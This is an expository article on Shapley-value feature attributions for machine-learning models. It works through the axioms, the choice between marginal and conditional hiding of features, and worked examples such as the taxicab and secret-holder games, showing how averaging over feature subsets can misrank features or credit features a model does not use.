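# Averaging over all feature subsets in Shapley explanations: lost locality and the choice of a best submodel

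## How a Shapley explanation scores the features of one prediction

A Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, called features. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a borrower will default from the borrower's income, age and existing debt. One borrower's values for these features form an instance. If the model outputs 0.30 for this borrower and its average output over all borrowers is 0.12, a Shapley explanation splits the gap of 0.18 into one score per feature. The scores could be +0.15 for debt, +0.05 for age and −0.02 for income. They add up to the gap, and a negative score means that the feature's value lowered the prediction on balance.

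The formula for the scores comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might share what its members earn together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. In machine learning it is best known through SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

Averaging over all feature subsets is hardly necessary for some models. In a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's score is just its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. Averaging matters when features interact, because the effect of one value then depends on which other features are already in the subset.

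A Shapley explanation considers every combination of known and unknown feature values, including the one where nothing is known. Ignoring one value at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves can miss values that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) show this in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with a model that computes "$x_1$ OR $x_2$", so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. For the instance (1, 1), ignoring either value leaves the output at 1, because the other value is enough to guarantee it. Each value therefore looks irrelevant, although the two together are the whole reason for the output.

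### From subsets to scores

Let $D$ be the set of the model's $d$ features. A feature subset $S$, called a "coalition" in game theory, contains the features whose values we treat as known; the rest are hidden. A value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset. For now, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the instance's own values and the rest have random values. Then $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction, and $v(D)$ is the prediction for this instance.

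The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a subset $S$ is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the change when $i$ joins the known features. A feature has one marginal contribution for each of the $2^{d-1}$ subsets of the other features, and its Shapley value is a weighted average of them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The weights look arbitrary until one thinks about orders. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in random order. There are $d!$ possible orders. Feature $i$ comes directly after exactly the features in $S$ in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of them, since the features before it can come in $|S|!$ arrangements and the features after it in $(d-|S|-1)!$. So the weight on $S$ is the probability that a random order puts exactly $S$ before $i$, and the Shapley value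 is the average change in $v$ at the moment when $i$ becomes known, taken over all orders. (One consequence is that each subset size carries the same total weight, as *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) points out.)

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, by Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, has a three-player example that makes it easy to check that the two readings match. Player 1 adds 7 to the group's value in four of the six orders and 2 in the two orders where player 1 comes last, so the average is 32/6, or about 5.3. The subset formula gives the same result with four terms instead of six. It puts weight 1/3 on the empty subset (where player 1 adds 7), 1/6 on each single other player (7 again) and 1/3 on the pair of other players (2).

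For the OR model, we assume that all four input combinations are equally likely. With neither value known, the output is 1 in three of the four cases, so $v(\varnothing) = 3/4$. Once either value is known to be 1, the output must be 1, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. The two features can be ordered in two ways, each with weight 1/2.

| Order in which the values become known | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 |
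|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The two scores add up to 1/4, the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Each feature contributes nothing once the other value is known, so all of the credit comes from the empty subset, where nothing about the instance is known. Counting that contribution seems right here, and the one-at-a-time method left it out.

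The scores also belong to this instance only. At (0, 1) the same model gives −1/8 to feature 1 and 3/8 to feature 2.

### The four axioms

Shapley did not start from the average. He listed properties that a division of the group's earnings should have, and proved that only one formula has them all. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the four that are now standard. Carried over to features, they are:

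- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, with nothing left over.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any subset scores zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them get the same score.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two. For a model that adds the outputs of two decision trees, one can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

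(Shapley's own list had three items. As Sobolev records in the encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, his version of efficiency already covered null players.)

Only one formula satisfies these axioms. Any value function is a sum of separate amounts, one for each group of features, and a group's amount is included only when all its members are known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call these amounts interactions. For any single interaction, the features outside the group are null players, so they get nothing. The features inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the amount equally. By additivity, a feature's score is the sum of its shares over all groups, so the axioms determine every score. In the OR model, each value has an interaction of 1/4 on its own, and the pair has one of −1/4 because the second value adds nothing once the first is known. Each feature gets 1/4 minus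 half of 1/4, which is 1/8 again. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that this equal splitting always gives the weighted average over subsets.

Anyone who accepts the four axioms and the value function must therefore also accept the average over all subsets. Rejecting additivity, the axiom with the least obvious connection to fairness, does little to change this. According to Hart, Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value remains the only solution when a single requirement, that a feature's score depend only on its own marginal contributions, replaces additivity and the null player axiom. Lundberg and Lee rely on Young's result when they argue that SHAP is the only method of its class with certain desirable properties.

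The axioms do not determine which value function $v$ to use. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, stress that the scores are unique only once $v$ has been chosen, and that they vary greatly between choices of $v$.

### Refitting a submodel or hiding features

Most trained models cannot run with missing inputs, so computing $v(S)$ requires a submodel, a predictor that uses only the features in $S$. There are two ways to get one.

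To get a prediction from the features in $S$ alone, one can train a new model on them and run it on the instance. A full calculation then requires a model for every subset: 1,024 models for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Alternatively, one can keep the full model and hide the remaining features by drawing their values from a reference distribution and averaging the outputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained new models in their 2009 work and switched to hiding features in 2010, treating every possible feature value as equally likely.

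Refitting a model on a subset of features measures what those features could predict, because the refitted model can rely more on them to compensate for the missing ones. Hiding features needs no retraining, but it leaves the full model's parameters unchanged, so it measures how that particular model responds to the subset.

There are two main ways to hide features. Marginal hiding draws the hidden values without regard to the known ones, while conditional hiding draws them from cases that match the known values. The choice can change the scores considerably. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, they agree in 90% of cases, and the instance is (1, 1). Under marginal hiding, fixing $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output, so feature 1 gets the whole gap of 0.5 and feature 2 gets zero. Under conditional hiding, knowing that $x_2 =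 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. Feature 2 then contributes 0.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes last, so its score is the average, 0.2, and feature 1 gets the remaining 0.3.

The model never uses $x_2$, yet $x_2$ receives two fifths of the credit. Refitting would give the same result here, because if the label always equals $x_1$, a good model trained on $x_2$ alone also outputs 0.9.

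Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. Statisticians found the same effect in linear regression, where a regressor (an input variable) with a coefficient of zero can still receive a share of the explained variance if it correlates with a useful regressor. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, defends that share when the question is causal, because the regressor may influence the outcome through the others. This defence does not apply if the question is only which inputs this model uses.

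Explanations called SHAP can use different versions of the scores. Lundberg and Lee define the scores with the conditional expectation, but they approximate it by assuming independent features to make the computation manageable, which amounts to marginal hiding. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. They also list a version that replaces the hidden values with one fixed reference point instead of a distribution. The scores also depend on the population used for the reference distribution.

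These issues are separate from the complaint about averaging over subsets. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) assumes independent features and exact computation throughout its criticism of Shapley explanations, so correlation and sampling error cannot explain the problems it identifies.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

The Shapley formula can score features over a whole dataset as well as for a single prediction. In what Rozemberczki and colleagues call the feature selection game, $v(S)$ measures how well a model trained on the features in $S$ fits a dataset. The scores then describe how much each feature contributes to the model's overall performance, which is a global explanation rather than a local explanation of one prediction.

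A common global value function is the share of the variance of the outcome $Y$ that the features in $S$ explain, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_S])/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Adding a feature never lowers this share, and a higher share means a better set of predictors. The local value function $v(S)$ is an expected prediction, so a higher value does not mean a better set. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that it is unclear whether the local value function measures a subset's predictive power.

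In the OR model with equally likely inputs, either feature alone explains 1/3 of the variance globally, so the feature added second contributes the remaining 2/3. Locally, at (1, 1), the feature added second contributes nothing. So the subset that makes a feature look useful differs between the global and local cases, even though the model and input distribution are the same.

Local contributions can cancel, which Amoukou and Brunel count as a further weakness. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model outputs 1 at (1, 1), 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 3 at (0, 0). The average output is 1, and so is the prediction at (1, 1). Learning either value first lowers the expected output to 1/2, and learning the other brings it back to 1. Each feature's score is the average of −1/2 and +1/2, which is zero, although changing either value would change the output.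 Contributions to the global measure cannot cancel because they are never negative.

### Where the average came from

Statisticians were averaging over orders well before anyone explained single predictions this way. In regression with correlated inputs, the variance that a regressor explains depends on when it enters the model. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed in 1980 to average over all orders of entry. Kruskal made the idea better known in 1987 with a slightly different variant, reasoning that one should average over all orders only when the regressors have no relevant, known order. According to Grömping, Stufken noticed in 1992 that the method was equivalent to the Shapley value, and Lipovetsky and Conklin reinvented it from game theory in 2001. All of this work concerned refitted models and the variance they explained over a dataset.

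Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the average over all feature subsets to single predictions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) then described retraining on every subset as the brute-force way to compute the resulting feature scores, and SHAP followed a year later.

Kruskal averaged over orders because a regression analyst does not know which order is relevant. That reason does not easily apply to explaining a prediction, because a trained model receives all its inputs at once and there is no unknown order. The case for averaging therefore has to rest on the axioms, which fix the weights on the assumption that every subset counts. Amoukou and Brunel see no strong justification for that assumption, because some subsets predict badly and may only add noise to the scores. This leaves open whether only the subsets that predict well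 should count.

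## Average contribution and contribution to the best submodel

Subsets that predict badly have a lot of weight in a Shapley value, so it matters whether they ought to count. In a model with ten features, the nine features other than the one being scored form 512 subsets, with sizes from 0 to 9, and each size gets a total weight of 1/10. The empty subset and the full set of nine are each the only subset of their size, so each has a weight of 1/10, while the 126 subsets of size 4 share 1/10 among them. What a feature adds when nothing else about the instance is known therefore counts 126 times as much as what it adds to any particular group of four. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that particular small or large subsets are much more likely to come up than particular medium-sized ones.

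### How often a feature's partners are missing

The size of a subset matters less than which features it contains. Suppose a feature is useful only in combination with $k$ particular partners and, as before, the features become known in random order. Each of these $k+1$ features is equally likely to be the last of them to become known, so the feature comes after all its partners with probability $1/(k+1)$. This probability is the total weight on subsets that contain all the partners, and it doesn't depend on how many other features are in the model.

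A feature that adds $c$ when all $k$ partners are known, and nothing otherwise, therefore scores $c/(k+1)$. Suppose a fraud model's output rises by 0.8 once four warning signs are all known to be present, and doesn't change while any of them is unknown. Each sign scores 0.2, although hiding any one of them would lower the output by the full 0.8. This effect is called dilution, and it occurs because the average includes many subsets in which the feature adds nothing. It follows from the equal splitting of interactions, for which *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives a formula in which interactions with one other feature count half, those with two others a third, and so on.

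A score of 0.2 is not too low if four equal signs have to divide 0.8 among them, since four scores of 0.8 would add up to 3.2. But the score is misleading if the reader takes it as the amount that would be lost without that sign.

By contrast, a redundant feature that becomes useless once $k$ others are all known can still earn credit from every subset that lacks at least one of them. Those subsets have $k/(k+1)$ of the weight, which is half when $k=1$ and three quarters when $k=3$. How much credit the feature actually earns depends on what it adds in those subsets.

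These two effects can produce identical scores in opposite situations. Suppose two features are exact copies, so that either one is worth $c$ and both together are also worth $c$. Now suppose instead that two features are worth nothing separately and $c$ together. Each feature scores $c/2$ in both cases, but dropping one feature loses nothing in the first case and all of $c$ in the second. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves more generally that SHAP scores cannot be used to distinguish features that work together from features that repeat each other, because both kinds of interaction enter the score in equal shares.

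Enouen and Liu also propose a practical check, which is to train a generalized additive model (a sum of separate curves, one per feature) on the same data. If it matches the accuracy of the complex model, interactions matter little and the SHAP scores can generally be trusted. If it is less accurate, the scores may be obscuring important interactions. They found a large gap in accuracy on a bird image classification task.

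### The model-averaging argument

Fryer and colleagues turned the weight on poor subsets into an argument against choosing features by their Shapley values. With its unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. A Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over all submodels, so it is a form of model averaging.
2. Someone who selects features wants an optimal submodel, meaning one that predicts as well as possible without superfluous features.
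3. A feature's average performance across all submodels need not indicate its performance in the optimal ones.
4. So ranking features by Shapley value can discard features that the best submodel needs, or keep features that it doesn't need.

The premise about model averaging is exactly true for some value functions. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) starts from a feature's leave-one-out score, which is the rise in prediction error when one refits the model without that feature. One can compute this score in the full model or in any submodel that contains the feature. If the value function measures squared prediction error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of these scores over all submodels. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why anyone analysing a statistical model should care about most of these submodels, since most have large prediction errors.

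Averaging models can be reasonable, and statisticians often do it when they don't know which model is right. But they usually give more weight to models that fit the data better, whereas Shapley weights depend only on how many features a subset contains. A submodel that predicts no better than chance gets the same weight as an excellent submodel of the same size.

Looking only at the full model can also mislead, as the OR model showed. In Verdinelli and Wasserman's version of this problem, the outcome depends on one feature with coefficient $\beta$, and all $d$ features are perfect copies of each other. The important feature then has a leave-one-out score of zero. They also consider its Shapley value, which is $\beta^2/d$ if the features have variance 1, misleading when $d$ is large. So the argument against averaging doesn't justify leaving features out one at a time instead.

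One example is enough to show that average and best-submodel performance can differ. How large the difference can get matters more, as does whether it changes the ranking of the features or only their scores.

### Sharing a taxi

Fryer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a taxicab game. Three passengers live along the same road and would pay 3, 7 and 10 to ride alone. A shared taxi costs as much as the longest ride in the group, so any group that includes the third passenger has a value of 10.

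The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. All three passengers split the fare for the first 3 units of road equally, passengers 2 and 3 split the fare for the next 4, and passenger 3 alone pays for the last 3. This is a reasonable way to divide a taxi fare.

Now suppose the passengers are features and the value is predictive power. Feature 3 alone reaches 10, as much as all three together, so the best submodel contains only feature 3. Features 1 and 2 still receive 4 of the 10 units, all of it from orders in which they become known before feature 3. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this because it only applies to features that add nothing to *any* subset. Someone who keeps every feature with a positive score would keep all three.

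Real data can have this structure. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus more noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus more noise. If $X_1$ and each noise term have variance 1, the features on their own explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, and a group explains as much as its best member. This is the taxicab game with different fares. The scores are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is known.

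In both cases the needed feature still ranks first. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove that if one feature makes another uninformative about the outcome, but not the other way round, the first always has the higher Shapley value. They assume that the data follow a causal network without accidental cancellations and that the value function rewards accurate prediction. An unneeded feature can therefore overtake a needed one only if it carries some information that the needed feature lacks.

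### The secret holder

In the secret-holder game of Fryer and colleagues, the ranking goes wrong. Feature 1 scores 2 and the other two features score 4 each, although feature 1 belongs to both of the best pairs. Keeping the two features with the highest scores therefore gives the worst pair.

A thermometer with a variable error produces these scores. Suppose we want to predict the true temperature, which has a variance of 10. Features 2 and 3 are two displays of the same thermometer, so both show the true temperature plus the same error. Feature 1 records the error, which is independent of the temperature and has a variance of about 4.3. Feature 1 alone doesn't help predict the temperature, but subtracting it from either display gives the temperature exactly. Either display alone explains 7 of the 10 units of variance.

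| Features known | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Error record only | 0 |
| One display, or both displays | 7 |
| Error record and at least one display | 10 |

The error record adds 0 if it becomes known first and 3 if it comes second or last. Each position has a probability of 1/3, so the error record's score is 2. A display adds 7 if it comes first, 10 if it comes second, after the error record, and 0 if the other display is already known. Its average over all orders is 4.

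Both effects described above occur here. The error record contributes only when a display is already known, so the third of the orders in which it comes before both displays lower its average score. Each display adds nothing once the other is known, but it still receives credit in the half of the orders in which it comes before the other. The two displays together explain 7 units, while the error record and one display explain all 10.

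A display is more useful than the error record to someone who can have only one of them, and the scores reflect this, so the error record is not undervalued in every sense. But the scores can't be used to choose which two features to keep, because that depends on what the features do in combination.

### When the unneeded feature has the highest score

Ma and Tourani constructed two examples in which an unneeded feature has a higher Shapley value than every needed one. They define the needed features as the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome.

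In one example, the outcome $T$ is the sum of three independent features, $A$, $B$ and $C$, plus random noise. A fourth feature, $S$, is the same sum plus its own noise. $A$, $B$, $C$ and both noise terms each have a variance of 4. The value of a subset of features is its $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression on the subset explains.

$S$ is a good summary of the other three features, so it explains 9/16 of the variance by itself, compared with 1/4 for $A$, $B$ or $C$. But $A$, $B$ and $C$ together explain 3/4, and adding $S$ to them gains nothing. Working out the marginal contributions from the subset values shows where the scores come from:

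| Number of other features known | Average gain from adding $S$ | Average gain from adding $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value | 0.255 | 0.165 |

Every row has a weight of 1/4. The last row before the total is the only one that compares the features in the presence of all the others, but it has no more influence than the first. Keeping the three features with the highest scores means keeping $S$ and two of the others. This submodel has an $R^2$ of 5/8, lower than the 3/4 for $A$, $B$ and $C$.

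In Ma and Tourani's other example, $A$ and $B$ are binary, and the outcome mostly depends on whether they are equal. A feature $C$ with four possible values indicates, with some error, which combination of $A$ and $B$ is present. The value of a subset is the accuracy of the best possible guess. It is 0.5 with no features, 0.525 with $A$ or $B$ alone, about 0.82 with $C$ alone, and 0.9 with $A$ and $B$. Adding $C$ to $A$ and $B$ doesn't improve the accuracy, yet the score of $C$ is 0.219, more than $A$ and $B$ have together (0.181).

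$A$ raises the accuracy by 0.375 when it is added to $B$ alone, but only one of the six orders puts $B$ first, $A$ second and $C$ third, so this gain adds just 0.0625 to $A$'s average contribution. The accuracy of $C$ comes from $A$ and $B$, and in a sense $C$ is credited with their joint effect because it contains both halves of the information in one feature.

Ma and Tourani call their examples possibility results and leave open how common such reversals are in real datasets. The examples refute the rule that higher-scoring features are always the ones to keep, but they do not show that the rule usually fails.

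Fryer and colleagues ran simulations based on Ma and Tourani's examples and scored the features with three methods. The first is the Shapley value of $R^2$, as above. The second is the mean absolute SHAP score, which averages the absolute values of a feature's SHAP scores over all predictions in the dataset. The third is SAGE, a global method from Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). SAGE is also a Shapley value, but its value function measures how much knowing the features in a subset reduces the average loss of one trained model over the dataset.

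| Method | Unneeded feature $S$ | Each of $A$, $B$ and $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of $R^2$ | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Mean absolute SHAP score | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SAGE | 1 | 4 |

The $R^2$ scores agree with Ma and Tourani's calculation, and the SHAP scores also rank the unneeded feature higher. SAGE ranks the features correctly by a wide margin, even though it averages over the same subsets with the same weights.

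### Why SAGE gets it right

The reason is how SAGE hides features. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional hiding, but their algorithm uses marginal hiding because conditional hiding is hard to compute. They acknowledge that this changes the properties of the scores, since a feature that the model doesn't use then always gets a score of zero.

The ideal model in the first Markov boundary example outputs $A + B + C$ and ignores $S$. Under marginal hiding, knowing any one of $A$, $B$ and $C$ reduces its mean squared error by 4 no matter what else is known, so each of them scores 4 and $S$ scores 0. The simulated SAGE scores of 4 and 1 are close to this. The score of 1 for $S$ probably means that the trained model relied on it a little.

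The result is different under conditional hiding, where the unneeded feature $S$ again ranks first. Covert and colleagues show that for an ideal model and squared error, the exact version of SAGE measures the same thing as refitting the best model on every subset. The scores are then the Shapley values of $R^2$ multiplied by the outcome's variance of 16, which gives about 4.1 for $S$ and 2.6 for each of the others. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proves more generally that exact SAGE gives positive credit to an unneeded feature that correlates with a needed one.

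The hiding method matters just as much for SHAP. For the ideal model, exact conditional hiding would give mean absolute scores of about 1.21 for $S$ and 1.15 for each of the others, while marginal hiding would give 0 and 1.6. The simulated values of 1.4 and 1.1 are much closer to the conditional scores.

In these examples, the wrong ranking comes from combining the average with a value function that lets $S$ stand in for missing features. With marginal hiding, $S$ gets no credit for standing in, and averaging over all subsets doesn't distort the ranking. Using the last row of contributions above instead of the average would also have corrected the ranking, since with all other features known, $S$ adds nothing and $A$ adds 0.125.

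However, marginal hiding doesn't always solve the problem. In the thermometer example, a model that subtracts the error record from one display and ignores the other is perfect. If only that display is known, the model's mean squared error is about 4.3, because it subtracts a random error instead of the actual one, which on average corrects nothing. Learning the error record then reduces the mean squared error by 4.3. But if the error record becomes known before the display, the model subtracts the error without having the reading it applies to, and the mean squared error rises by 4.3. The two contributions have equal weight, so they cancel exactly.

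The error record therefore scores zero, the same as the display that the model ignores, although the model would be much worse without the error record. Here, averaging hides a feature's performance in the best submodel even with the version of SAGE that ranked features correctly above. Marginal hiding also contributes to the failure because it combines error records with readings they don't belong to.

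### From selecting features to explaining a prediction

One reply is that these are feature-selection problems for whole datasets, while a Shapley explanation of a single prediction doesn't select features. Zheng and Raskutti say that attribution measures how much a feature contributes to a prediction, whereas selection determines whether the feature is redundant when all the others are available. Sarpong and Commey call the use of a global Shapley score for selection "a separate modelling decision".

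*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) makes a similar distinction between attributive importance, which concerns a particular trained model, and selective importance, which should identify the features that generate the outcome. A bank that explains its loan decisions needs attributive importance. If the model rejected someone because of their credit score, the score is the explanation, even if income was the true cause of the risk. A researcher who tests for racial bias may need selective importance, because a model can avoid using race even when its training data are heavily biased.

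The reply does refute the conclusion about discarding features, because a low score in an explanation doesn't remove a feature from the model. The reply also weakens the complaint about the taxicab game, since giving some credit to features 1 and 2 is a mistake only if credit is supposed to mean that a feature is indispensable.

The arithmetic, however, is the same for a single prediction. The weights don't depend on what the value function measures, so the subsets that contain all $k$ partners a feature needs still carry only $1/(k+1)$ of the weight. The misranking in the first Markov boundary example also reappears. For an instance with $A = B = C = 2$ and $S = 6$, a model that outputs $A + B + C$ predicts 6, and its average output is 0. Under conditional hiding, learning $S$ raises the expected output by 4.5 if no other features are known, by 2.67 if one is, by 1 if two are and by 0 if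 all three are. $S$ gets the average of these, 2.04, while $A$, $B$ and $C$, which the model actually adds up, get only 1.32 each.

A reader of this explanation would probably conclude that $S$ was the main reason for the prediction, although changing $S$ would not change the output. Under marginal hiding the scores would be 2, 2, 2 and 0, which describe this model perfectly. As with SAGE, then, a critic of the single-prediction score has to say which hiding method they mean.

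Marginal hiding also does better on the thermometer when it explains one prediction instead of a whole dataset. If the temperature and the error both average zero, the display's score is its reading, and the error record's score is minus the recorded error. The value function now measures the model's output instead of its accuracy, and revealing the error record changes the output by the same amount whether or not the display is known. The cancellation that made the error record look useless in SAGE therefore doesn't occur.

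The idea of an optimal submodel is harder to apply to single predictions. Amoukou and Brunel apply the premise about average and optimal performance to them almost unchanged, although a higher local value doesn't mean a better subset. In the instance above, the expected output is 4.5 with $S$ known and 2 with $A$ known. For an instance with a negative prediction, the more informative subset could have the lower value. The critics can show, for one prediction as well as for a dataset, that averaging mixes a feature's contributions from very different contexts. But to say that the average hides what the feature does in the *best* context, they first need a criterion for ranking the subsets at that instance.

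## Credit for features the model does not use at this instance

If a model doesn't use a feature's value at the instance being explained, the feature arguably deserves no credit, whichever subset of features is best. Amoukou and Brunel show that a Shapley explanation can credit such a feature anyway. They attribute this to averaging over all subsets, which they say makes the explanation less local.

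### A model with two parts

Their example has six independent features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The model is

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0 \\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

$X_6$ is a switching feature, meaning its value determines which part of the model applies. The model never uses $X_5$. A lender might use a model like this to judge employees on one pair of figures and self-employed people on another.

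Suppose an instance has $x_1 = 0.2$, $x_2 = 0.1$, $x_3 = 0.9$, $x_4 = 0$ and $x_6 = -0.5$. The first part applies, so the prediction is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The average prediction is 0, so the scores have to add up to 0.3.

While $X_6$ is hidden, each part applies with probability 1/2, so learning that $X_3$ is 0.9 raises the expected output by 0.45. Once we know that $X_6$ is −0.5, only the first part can apply, and learning $X_3$ changes nothing. A random order puts $X_3$ before $X_6$ half the time, so $X_3$ scores half of 0.45, or 0.225. The other features, apart from $X_6$ itself, work the same way:

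| Feature | Value | Contribution before $X_6$ is known | Contribution after $X_6$ is known | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| $X_2$ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| $X_3$ | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_5$ | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning $X_6$ adds half of the already known part of $X_1 + X_2$ to the expected output and subtracts half of the already known part of $X_3 + X_4$. Each of these four features comes before $X_6$ in half of the orders, so the score of $X_6$ is (0.3 − 0.9)/4 = −0.15. The scores then sum to 0.3, as they should.

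$X_3$ therefore gets the highest score, even though it has no effect on this prediction. Switching to marginal hiding, which fixed the scores in some earlier examples, doesn't help here because it is the same as conditional hiding when features are independent.

Amoukou and Brunel give the score of an unused feature with coefficient $a_i$ as $K a_i (x_i - E[X_i])$, where $K$ is proportional to the probability that $X_6 > 0$. This is the feature's score in an ordinary linear model, multiplied by $K$. Counting the orders shows that $K$ is half of that probability, so 1/4 in the example. For used features, the factor is $1 - K$, or 3/4. An unused feature can therefore score higher than a used one only if its value is more extreme or its coefficient is larger. With equal coefficients, $x_3$ has to be more than three times as large as $x_1$.

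The instance above is unfavourable. For random instances, an unused feature outranks both used ones in only one case in 18 (leaving $X_6$ aside), and unused features take about 20% of the top two places among $X_1$ to $X_4$. Amoukou and Brunel report a 59% error rate in their own experiments with this model, far more than the averaging alone can explain.

The problem is worse for instances in a small part of the population. If $X_6$ were positive for 90% of cases, the factors would be 0.55 for the used features and 0.45 for the unused ones. An employee who applied to a lender with mostly self-employed customers would get an explanation based almost as much on the formula for the self-employed as on the one that produced the decision.

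### The theorem for piecewise-linear models

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that divide the feature space into boxes $A_1, \dots, A_m$. Each box sets a range $A_{i,k}$ for every feature $i$ (possibly the whole number line) and has its own linear function $f_k$ with coefficients $a_{i,k}$. If the features are independent, the score of feature $l$ is a sum of one component per box, $\phi_l = \sum_k \phi_l^k$, with

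$$\phi_l^k = \left(\frac{\mathbb{1}[x_l \in A_{l,k}]}{P(X_l \in A_{l,k})} - 1\right)\sum_{S} w(S)\,v_k(S) \;+\; a_{l,k}\bigl(x_l - E[X_l \mid X_l \in A_{l,k}]\bigr)\sum_{S} w(S)\,q_k(S)$$

The sums run over all subsets $S$ of the other features, and $w(S)$ is the usual Shapley weight. The term $v_k(S)$ is the share of the expected output that comes from box $k$ given the features in $S$, and $q_k(S)$ is the probability that the case falls in box $k$ given the features in $S$ and feature $l$.

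The first term covers the feature's role as a switch. Learning $x_l$ either confirms one of the conditions for box $k$, which makes the box more likely, or rules the box out. If the box sets no condition on feature $l$, the fraction equals 1 and the term disappears. In the example, the whole score of $X_6$ comes from this term, with +0.075 from the part its value confirms and −0.225 from the part it rules out.

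The second term covers the feature's role as an input to the linear function $f_k$. It multiplies the feature's coefficient by the distance between its value and its average in the box, and by the average probability of being in the box. That probability can be positive even for boxes that don't contain the instance, as long as the features that keep the instance out are hidden. This is how $X_3$ gets 1 × 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225.

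If an instance fails a box's conditions on $r$ different features, an unused feature gets credit from that box only when it becomes known before all $r$ of them. This happens in $1/(r+1)$ of the orders, by the same counting as for a feature with several partners. Boxes that differ from the instance's own box in many conditions therefore each contribute less, but a large model can have many of them.

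Amoukou and Brunel conclude that a feature can receive credit even if it is both locally and globally irrelevant. In their theorem, "globally irrelevant" means only that the model does not use the feature to draw the boundaries between boxes. $X_3$ is globally irrelevant in this sense, although it matters as much as $X_1$ over the whole population. The theorem does not show that Shapley explanations credit features the model never uses. If a feature is not used to draw boundaries and its coefficient is zero in every box, both terms are zero, so its score is zero, like that of $X_5$, as the null player axiom requires.

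Amoukou and Brunel also say their result applies to neural networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, which split the input space into many linear regions. These regions usually have slanted boundaries, so the formula doesn't cover them as it stands. The mechanism should still carry over, because it only requires that changing the hidden features can move a case into another region.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a related argument from logic. It calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible explanation, which is a set of known values that guarantees the prediction and includes no unnecessary ones. $X_3$ is irrelevant by this definition too, since the only irreducible explanation of the output 0.3 consists of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$. The paper proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with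 arbitrarily many variables, but it leaves open how common such functions are. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute Shapley value.

*Null importance* (2026) describes a similar effect for prediction error over a whole dataset, where a redundant feature gets credit from smaller submodels because it supplies information that another feature would otherwise provide. In the two-part model, no feature carries information about any other, and the credit comes from the switch.

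### Contributions that cancel

The second problem Amoukou and Brunel identify is that positive and negative contributions can cancel. In an earlier example, this gave two independent binary features scores of zero. When that model is rescaled so that its average output is zero, it outputs 0 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −4 at (0, 0).

At (1, 1), each feature contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other. Both therefore get a score of zero, the same as a feature the model never uses, although each changes the expected prediction in every context.

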